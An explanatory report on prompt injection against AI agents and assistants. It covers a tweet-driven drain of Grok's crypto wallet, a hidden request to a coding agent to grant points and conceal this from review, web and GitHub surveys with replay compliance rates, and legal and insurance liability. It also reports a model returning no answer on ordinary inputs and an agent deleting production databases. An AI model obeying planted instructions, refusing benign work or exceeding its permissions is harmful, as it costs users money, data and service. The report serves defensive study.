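Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2026, an attacker sent Grok a coded message that led Grok and Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

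Bankr's founder said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. This is risky when the account belongs to a chatbot that answers strangers in public. The attacker had also noticed that the wallet held a membership token, which seems to have expanded what the wallet could transfer.

This was a real attack with a measured loss. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80 per cent of the money had been returned and the rest, about $30,000 on the lower valuation, was in dispute. The AI Incident Database also lists other holders of DRB tokens as allegedly harmed. A sudden sale could lower the value of their tokens, but the entry doesn't measure any such loss.

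The losses from a second breach soon afterwards are well documented, but prompt injection is only a suspected cause. According to *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*, an attacker took roughly $150,000 from 14 users' wallets, and Bankr pledged to reimburse them. A security expert quoted by AMBCrypto (2026) suspected another combined attack on Grok and Bankr's bot. But Bankr also warned that the attacker might have the wallets' seed phrases, the master secrets that give full control of a wallet. Tricking a bot into making a transfer would not by itself reveal those.

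#### A hobby project and a self-hosted assistant

Kings_Herald is a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Players suggest new features, the bot files their suggestions on GitHub, and a coding agent writes the code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found a suggestion that also asked the agent to give the requester a million points whenever anyone used a new command, and to keep this secret during review. In an offline test, none of five models carried out the request.

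The attacker wanted only an advantage in a game, but the same design would be dangerous in a shop. If a shop's coding agent turned customers' suggestions into changes to the refund assistant, a customer could ask for a hidden exception to the refund rules. If the agent added it, everyone else who used the assistant would be relying on altered code.

The clearest case for open-weight models is the self-hosted bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues used to reach copies of other customers' code. Those customers could have lost their data because of a bug report in somebody else's project. But the attackers were researchers, so this too is a demonstrated weakness with no known loss.

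### Injected text in the wild

Incidents show that attacks can succeed, but not how often people plant instructions for AI systems. To measure this, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive called Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses. Including additional results from two internet-scanning services, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. An injection could have several aims:

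| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites or servers |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, while comments and other user contributions accounted for under 2 per cent. Many website owners want to stop AI companies from copying their pages, and a common instruction tells the model to produce random numbers. The few attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to private records.

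Few of these instructions would have worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure. A builder who saves money by using a small model and converting pages to plain text could therefore make injections more likely to succeed.

#### Attacks on GitHub

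Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to AI agents. They searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. They used language models to select candidates, then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand. The manual review showed that only 32 of the 1,019 items the second model had labelled as attacks were attacks.

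They found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI agents, about 16 per million items. Two-thirds were notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 tried to make an agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to fake the agent's decision. Eleven of the 43 came from a single account that wanted agents to promote its projects. The 43 attacks include some that may have come from security researchers, since a project can't easily tell an unannounced test from a theft.

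Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, but the fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, fully or partly carried out eight. Projects often choose such models for work that runs on every bug report. Resisting an attack could also interrupt normal work. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, although in six of those it also returned none after the researchers removed the hidden text.

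Old attacks can remain dangerous because a later agent may read them. When the researchers checked again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in reports the projects had already closed.

#### What the rates mean for a shop

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million items with about 13 injections per million pages on the open web. The web figure is slightly too high because it includes results from the scanning services, which came from searching for injections rather than sampling ordinary pages. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 per million.

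Neither rate is a good guide to how many malicious tickets a shop will receive. Most people who publish web pages have nothing to gain from a particular assistant, whereas a customer who wants a refund does. Résumés may be a better comparison, though there is no similar survey of tickets. An earlier study, which Nakibly and Babo cite, found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of real résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate on the open web.

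The threat may also be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. Established companies plant instructions too. Alibaba's cloud business sent agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026). The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Even if the purpose was defensive, agents that complied could have disclosed their users' private information.

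### Gaps in the record

Much of the research on prompt injection targets well-known closed products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026, and that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Finding a flaw in a famous product brings publicity, and large vendors usually have a procedure for receiving reports and publishing corrections. EchoLeak has an official vulnerability number and a detailed timeline even though it has no known victims.

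If the refund assistant paid £400 to a dishonest customer, the shop might record it as a mistake, and the firm could change the system prompt without telling anyone. Incident databases would probably miss the case too. According to the AI Incident Database, variants of a known incident, unlike other incidents, don't need to have been reported elsewhere, which implies that a new type of incident does.

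Losses that outsiders can see are also more likely to enter the public record. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so anyone can follow the money after an attack on Bankr, while a shop's payment records are private. Cline's case became public because its code and many of its records were already open. Outsiders have neither source of information about self-hosted systems inside companies.

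The GitHub study partly avoids this bias because its data came from a direct search for attacks rather than from victims' reports. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies, so attackers do seem to favour prominent targets. But the study also found attacks on eight projects with fewer than ten stars, not counting the account that attacked agents through its own projects. Kings_Herald had no stars, and few people outside the game would have heard about the attempt without such a search.

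Even this search covered only hidden text on one public website. It couldn't include private tickets, emails or documents, where a self-hosted business assistant is most likely to encounter an attack. So the shortage of documented losses from open-weight and prototype systems is weak evidence that such losses are rare, and it does little to help a builder estimate how many attacks to expect.

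## Who carries the loss under licences, contracts and insurance?

In the refund case, the £400 leaves the shop's account, so the shop bears the loss unless a contract, an insurance policy or the law moves it to someone else. The shop could pursue the customer who wrote the ticket, if that customer gave a real name and still has the money. Otherwise, it could seek the money from the two-person firm that built the assistant, and the firm could in turn seek it from the owner of its rented server and the lab that published the weights. Few people would go to court over £400, so suppose the trick spreads and 500 such tickets cost the shop £200,000 over a weekend.

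### What "as is" covers

The firm's only agreement with the lab is the licence that came with the weights. Many labs use standard licences written for ordinary software, such as the MIT License and Apache License 2.0.

Under the MIT License, which DeVault reprints in *Free software licenses explained*, the authors supply the software "as is", without any warranty (a promise about quality). The disclaimer covers promises that a court might otherwise read into the deal, such as fitness for a particular purpose, so the firm can't claim that the lab promised a model fit for handling refunds. The authors also refuse liability for damages, whether the claim rests on a contract or on a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence, which needs no contract). *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016) points out that "MIT License" names a family of forms that people have altered over the years, so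 the firm should read the licence file it downloaded.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* reaches much the same result in more detail. Section 7 makes the firm solely responsible for deciding whether the model is appropriate for its use, and the firm takes on the risks. Section 8 rules out damages of every kind, even if the lab knew they were possible. A lab whose own tests had shown the model obeying planted instructions could still rely on the clause. The licence makes exceptions for liability that the lab has accepted in writing and liability that the law imposes regardless, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts.

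These disclaimers have limits even without a statute. Section 8 excludes liability "to You", meaning the person who takes the licence. If the firm runs the model on its own server, the shop and its customers probably never take one, so the exclusion would not cover their claims. They may still have no good claim against the lab, but for other reasons.

The disclaimers also don't affect the firm's own promises. Suppose it gave the shop a copy of the model and guaranteed that the assistant ignores orders in tickets. Under section 9, anyone who passes on the work may offer such a guarantee, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the lab from any resulting claims. If the shop sued the lab over the guarantee, the firm would have to cover the lab's costs. If the firm keeps the model on its server, it probably isn't passing on the work, so it would owe the lab nothing under this clause,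 though it would still owe the shop what it had promised.

Some developers write their own licences. Liquid AI, which publishes the LFM models, says its *LFM License* is based on Apache 2.0 and that the key difference is a limit on commercial use. By that description, a builder who loses money to an injection is no better off than under Apache. The builder may be worse off, because a firm that outgrows the commercial limit loses permission to use the model and could face a copyright claim on top of the lost refunds.

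### Indemnities and caps from hosted services

If the firm had paid for a hosted model, it would have a commercial contract with a company that has money. The best-known protection in such contracts is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's costs from a particular kind of claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites indemnities in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud. These cover claims about intellectual property and model output, such as a publisher's complaint that generated text copies its book, and apply only if the customer has followed the provider's terms.

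The refund ticket infringes nobody's copyright, so this kind of indemnity would not return the shop's money. Leung and colleagues say the scope is narrow because providers are unwilling to accept open-ended liability for every application customers build. That is understandable, since the provider didn't decide to give the assistant a refund tool. But a buyer who sees "indemnity" in a comparison of services could easily assume it covers more.

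A commitment to keep the service secure might not help either, because the attack does not require breaking into the provider's servers. They would be running the model normally on whatever text the firm sent. To recover anything, the firm would need a commitment about how the model or the service handles planted instructions.

Even with such a commitment, a liability cap could make the claim nearly worthless. Contracts for hosted software commonly limit what the provider can owe, often to the fees the customer paid over a set period. If the cap were a year's fees and the firm had paid £900, it could recover at most £900 of the £200,000, even if it proved the provider was at fault.

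A company that hosts somebody else's open weights can take responsibility for its own machines and serving software, including the handling of forged role markers, but it can promise less about the model's behaviour. If it took the weights under MIT or Apache terms, it has no warranty from the lab to pass on, so it would bear the risk of any promise it made about resistance to override. NVIDIA's notice that it neither owns nor developed the DeepSeek model it hosts is consistent with that position.

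### Consumers, large customers and strangers

The contract between the firm and the shop matters more than any of these, because the firm is the only supplier that can make promises about the whole application. A small shop would probably accept the firm's standard terms, which may disclaim as much as the lab's licence does. A national retailer could demand that the firm keep complete logs, pay for refunds caused by planted instructions, and make the refund tool check warehouse records.

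The first two demands would help the retailer more than the third. A two-person firm with £20,000 in the bank can't pay £200,000, whatever it has signed, which is why large customers often ask small suppliers for proof of insurance. The retailer also shouldn't expect outsiders to blame its supplier. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide to AI risk that claimants may hold an organisation responsible for harmful output because it authorised the system and relied on it, even where the vendor contributed to the failure.

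If a hijacked assistant sends an honest customer's refund to somebody else, the shop still owes the customer the money, and the customer doesn't have to find out which model was involved. A consumer who runs OpenClaw at home with a downloaded model has no such business to turn to. They accepted the licences themselves and are host, deployer and user at once. Consumer law may still override some disclaimers.

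A third party may have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose the jacket was a gift, and the assistant discloses the recipient's address. The recipient never agreed to a disclaimer or a cap, so the contracts can't limit what they may claim. But they also can't sue under those contracts, so they would need a right that the law gives them without one, plus evidence that only the firm might hold. If the firm's contract with its host caps the host's liability, the firm could owe the recipient far more than it could recover from the host.

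### Verisk's general liability exclusions

Most US businesses that buy liability insurance have a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Many insurers build these policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, whose wording PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprinted:

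| Form | What an insurer can exclude |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

Each form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained system that can create content or responses. This changes very little for the stolen refunds. The shop has lost money, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway.

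The exclusions matter more when an override causes physical harm. If planted text in a product review led the shop's assistant to give false safety advice about a heater, and a customer's flat burned down, CG 40 47 could remove the cover. The definition does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake, or a self-hosted model from a purchased service. AI does not have to be the main cause either. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, says the exclusion could apply to a building job where the contractor used AI for a single estimate. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far these exclusions reach. No leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as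 Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

#### Filed exclusions and exclusions in use

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative-AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, repeats the lower figure under a headline about policies, but that figure counts regulatory filings. One form filed in forty states can produce forty records, and an insurer might then attach the form to every policy it sells or to none.

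*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of US insurance agents, makes the same distinction. Insurers often file a form early to secure permission, then use it only for customers they consider risky. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

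There is some direct evidence that insurers use AI exclusions, though not necessarily ISO's. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. The firm adds that customers may be able to negotiate such wording, an option that will help the national retailer more than the shop.

For the two-person firm, the more worrying exclusions are in errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers a supplier whose faulty work costs a client money. The firm would claim on this policy if the shop demanded its £200,000. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O and two other kinds of policy, which applies to both using and developing AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged that Berkley's exclusion rules out cover for 39 of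 the threats. They counted only three for Verisk's forms, but they read those forms cautiously on purpose and expect them to have a wider effect in practice. If the firm's policy has Berkley's wording, it may have no insurance for the main thing it sells.

### Cyber policies and the word "unauthorised"

Cyber insurers have mostly not followed liability insurers in excluding AI. The law firm Buchalter (2026) reported in May that most cyber policies did not yet contain express AI exclusions. Another law firm, Fenwick, notes that cyber policies could already cover data breaches involving AI systems before insurers began to address AI explicitly. Even without an exclusion, though, a policy pays only if the event fits its definition of an insured loss. One 2026 policy, from the Oregon lawyers' fund OSB PLF, covers claims for data or security breaches, and other policies require unauthorised access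 to a computer system.

Prompt injection fits these definitions awkwardly. Jeremy King, an insurance lawyer speaking on a podcast from the law firm Lowenstein, calls it a prime example of a new grey area, because an attacker can get a public chatbot to reveal protected data without intruding into any system. The cyber insurer Coalition describes a similar attack on a hospital's chatbot as a security failure, but warns that traditional policy wording may be inadequate. Coalition sells policies with clearer wording, so it has a reason to stress the gap.

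The dispute depends on what the customer had permission to do. Anyone may send the shop a ticket, but customers may not approve refunds. The shop could argue that the customer had no authority to operate the refund tool through a ticket. Its insurer could reply that the customer never entered the system, and that the assistant issued the refund with its own valid credentials.

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes an even harder case. In April 2026, a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. There was no attacker, so a policy written for losses caused by an intruder might not pay. With good logs, the shop can at least show that someone meant to steal.

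Stolen money may also fall under different terms from leaked data. In 2024, Coalition introduced an endorsement (a policy amendment) covering fraudulent payment instructions sent through deepfakes or other AI technology. In the refund case, a person wrote the fraudulent instruction and an AI carried it out. The shop could argue that the endorsement applies because the assistant then passed an instruction to the payment tool, but the wording seems better suited to a faked video call from the finance director.

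How an insurer counts the tickets could matter as much as the definition of an attack. If the shop had to bear the first £1,000 of each event and every ticket counted as a separate event, the insurer would pay nothing, because each refund was £400. If all 500 tickets counted as one event, it would pay £199,000. Some policies also set a much lower limit for AI claims. Salangsang's example is a policy with \$5 million of cover that pays at most \$500,000 for an AI loss.

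Leung and colleagues expect most injection claims to remain with cyber insurers. They reason that cyber insurance has adapted to cover new attacks before, including ransomware, and that its wording already covers much of what follows an injection, such as stolen credentials or copied data. Their second reason is weaker for the refund assistant, which gave away money without anyone stealing a password. The policy wording is also still changing. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing theirs in August, partly to decide whether an autonomous AI system can count as an attacker.

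### Insurance written for AI

A few insurers now sell cover that names AI failures. Leung and colleagues worked out from public materials how many of their 55 threats each product appears to cover:

| Product | What the seller offers | Threats apparently covered |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures, including data leaks, up to $50 million | 44 |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | Cyber events involving AI | 41 |
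| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million | 30 |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | 22 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | 16 |
| Munich Re aiSure | Backing for a supplier's guarantee of its AI's performance | 12 |

These counts are upper limits because the researchers recorded a threat as covered if the marketing named it or described a category that plausibly included it, and they did not examine the contracts. AIUC and Armilla have sold this cover for less than two policy years, and no loss records have been published for any of the specialist products to show how claims turn out.

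The refund firm may struggle to buy any of this insurance. AIUC ties its cover to a security audit, which a prototype without access controls would probably fail. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* mentions prompt injection as a risk, but the product is for companies with revenue above $250 million. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, which seems closer to what the firm needs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says most companies have not bought an AI-specific policy.

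Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covers or excludes what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. They argue that owners should remove one of the three before relying on insurance, and that insurers should check for the combination before offering a policy. The firm running the refund assistant could, for example, block its outgoing messages. This would protect customers' addresses, but the assistant could still pay out refunds, so the firm would need to restrict the refund tool separately.

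Insurers are most reluctant to cover a failure that hits many customers at once. Salangsang cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by a single AI provider's mistake. Some insurers already exclude such events, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses. Their analysis concerns large model providers, but a popular open-weight model could create the same problem. If the same planted text worked on thousands of self-hosted copies, claims could keep arriving long after the developer published better weights.

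## What does the law require, and of whom?

No general rule in the EU or the US requires every LLM application to resist prompt injection. The EU comes closest, with two regulations and a directive that take effect in stages up to 2028. Its liability rules mainly compensate people for injuries, damaged belongings and deleted files, not for stolen refunds. US law relies on older rules about negligence, defective products and deception. In both places, most legal duties fall on a business that builds open weights into a product, and very few fall on someone who gives the weights away without any business purpose.

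Suppose the two-person firm also supplies its refund assistant to shops in the EU and California.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that date, and the old directive from 1985 covered only those launched before it, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

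A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so by July 2026, and twelve other countries as having draft laws. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports that the national versions are starting to differ, for example on non-material damage. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

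The refund assistant is already in use, so the 1985 directive still applies to it, though lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. A later change could bring the assistant under the new rules. If the firm had supplied it only to summarise tickets and added the refund tool in 2027, the change might create a new hazard that the original risk assessment didn't cover. If so, the modified assistant would count as a new product.

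The new directive, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), settles whether software is a product. Under recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's server, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The shop could be a manufacturer too if it put its own brand on the assistant.

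#### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Result of an override | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The assistant pays £400 to a dishonest customer | No, because the shop is a company and has lost only money |
| It discloses a customer's address | No, because a privacy infringement alone doesn't count |
| A home assistant deletes family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
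| A home assistant deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the files have a professional use |
| False advice about a heater leads to a fire in a customer's flat | Probably, but the manufacturer has an argument against it |

One argument against the customer in the heater example is that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The customer could reply that the assistant is software, and that its defect was letting a stranger's review control its safety advice. The customer's argument seems stronger, because the review would not have controlled a sound product's advice, but no court has tested it under the new directive.

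The customer would claim for the disclosed address under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It requires security appropriate to the risk and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the organisation in charge of the data has to prove that its security was appropriate. Here that would probably be the shop, because it decides why and how the assistant uses customers' data. The shop could not avoid liability just by showing that a criminal wrote the ticket.

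#### When is an assistant defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, what other products it connects to and which cybersecurity rules apply. A vulnerability can be a defect, but the later release of a safer version, such as a lab's more resistant model weights, doesn't prove that the old one was defective.

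A manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection, since the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but a much weaker defence of an application in which a simple check in ordinary code would have prevented the harm, because the public can expect a builder to limit what a fallible component can do.

The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023, so the defence would not protect a two-person firm that had never heard of the attack.

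Manufacturers that can still update a product stay responsible for defects caused by missing security updates. The firm runs the assistant on its own server, so it would remain responsible if it ignored a weakness that emerged after launch. Under the recitals, a manufacturer is not responsible when a customer fails to install a supplied update, which should help a lab that has published more resistant weights.

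#### Proof and attackers

The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which would be difficult for someone who has never seen the assistant's logs. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

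A firm that kept no logs has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply unless another law required it to keep them. But keeping no logs is still a poor defence, because their absence would make the claimant's difficulties easier to show.

The firm also can't reduce what it owes an injured customer by blaming the attacker, and Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The firm can't rely on a disclaimer against an injured person either, but a customer's own negligence can reduce the payment.

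### Free software in a paid product

The European Union directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial activity. The directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software, or provides it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

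If a business builds that software into its own product, the business becomes liable for the software's defects and the volunteer stays exempt. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a model without a commercial purpose, and the two-person firm uses it in a home assistant. If a planted email makes the model delete a customer's photos, the customer can claim compensation from the firm but not from the hobbyist, and the firm can't use the fact that the weights were free as a defense.

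If the weights instead come from a lab acting commercially, the lab may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, in which case the customer can recover the full amount from either company. The lab has a defence if the design of the finished product caused the defect. It would probably argue that the firm let the model delete files without a backup or a confirmation step.

The companies can then divide the cost between themselves. However, the firm can't recover its payment from the lab if the lab was a small enterprise when it released the component and the firm had agreed by contract not to seek repayment.

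### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive applies after somebody has suffered harm. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), by contrast, regulates the security of hardware and software that businesses sell or supply in the EU. It applies in three steps, which DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
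| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including secure design and security updates |

The reporting duty therefore already applies, including to products that went on sale before it began. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* explains. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, followed by a final report. The regulation doesn't mention prompt injection, but it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include an assistant's tendency to obey planted instructions. The two-person firm would have to report on time, although the CRA exempts businesses of that size from fines for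 missing the 24-hour deadline.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They will also have to check components from others, including free ones. A firm that downloads a model will therefore have a legal reason to test how the model handles planted instructions.

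The requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities is awkward for LLMs, because every model in Gray Swan's competition had at least one. Read strictly, it could keep most tool-using assistants off the market. But the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a builder can probably comply by limiting the damage a hijacked model can do. The European Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 that authorities are expected to consult, although Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding.

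#### Hosted services

The CRA covers less software than the Product Liability Directive. It applies to software that customers install, and to remote processing that such a product needs to work. It usually doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a website. The ticket could hijack the refund assistant just as easily whether shops use it through a browser or through a program the firm gives them to install, but the firm may have no CRA duties in the first case and probably has all of them in the second.

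The CRA also generally doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance confirms this. Sorena's *Open source software* notes that a free download can still be commercial if the supplier makes money from related services. However, accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't make a project commercial.

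### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. Its clearest duty to resist attacks applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications, and doesn't start until December 2027. The refund assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. If customers talk to it directly, they must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI, but disclosing this doesn't make the assistant harder to hijack.

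#### Robustness of high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Hidden text in a résumé that tells a screening tool to rank the applicant first fits this description well, although prompt injection isn't listed by name.

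*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers distinguish changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those that occur without one. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, and accidental override probably belongs under errors. If a résumé quoted a sample prompt from the applicant's last job and the screening tool followed it, the provider would have failed to make the tool as resilient as possible, even though nobody had attacked it.

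Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. Providers must reach an "appropriate" level of security, and technical standards are meant to make that more precise. Those standards were late, which is the main reason EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules through the digital omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made several changes that matter here:

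| Subject | Position after the omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Rules apply from 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems that also fall under the CRA | Meeting the CRA's security requirements can count as meeting Article 15's |
| Suppliers of AI models to high-risk systems | They must agree in writing what information and help to provide |
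| Tests on real people before launch | More kinds of high-risk system can use the special procedure |

High-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply to them don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment firm could therefore release a screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. This gives builders a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, which is unfortunate for software that needs frequent security improvements.

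#### General-purpose models

Most open-weight language models from large labs are general-purpose AI models, which the EU AI Act regulates separately from the applications built on them. Their developers' duties began to apply in August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation, tell application builders about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

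Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. inno3's *Open Source and AI* lists the remaining duties as the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption removes the information that would help builders most with override, which is the documentation of a model's limits that they are entitled to when they use a closed model. Builders who download an exempt open model have to discover those limits by testing.

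The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must carry out adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern large-scale harm, so a developer could meet them without testing whether a ticket can trigger a refund. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers when those are not enough.

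The law provides a partial remedy for high-risk systems. A company that supplies a general-purpose model for such a system needs a written agreement with the system's provider, even if the model is under an open-source licence. Companies that publish other free tools or components don't need one. It is hard to see how a supplier can make these agreements when thousands of people download its model without identifying themselves.

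#### Testing before launch

The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, and that a system enters service when a company first uses it for its intended purpose, even if only its own staff have access. The refund assistant was exempt while it answered invented tickets on the founder's laptop. It lost the exemption at the latest when the clerk began using it for real refunds.

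A company can test a high-risk system on real people before launch under a special procedure, which requires an approved test plan and, normally, the participants' informed consent. The test can usually last no more than six months. Opening public sign-ups for a "beta" does not meet any of these conditions.

### "Open-weight" and "prototype" as legal categories

The exemptions in these laws are for free and open-source software or models, not for open-weight models as such, and many open-weight releases don't qualify.

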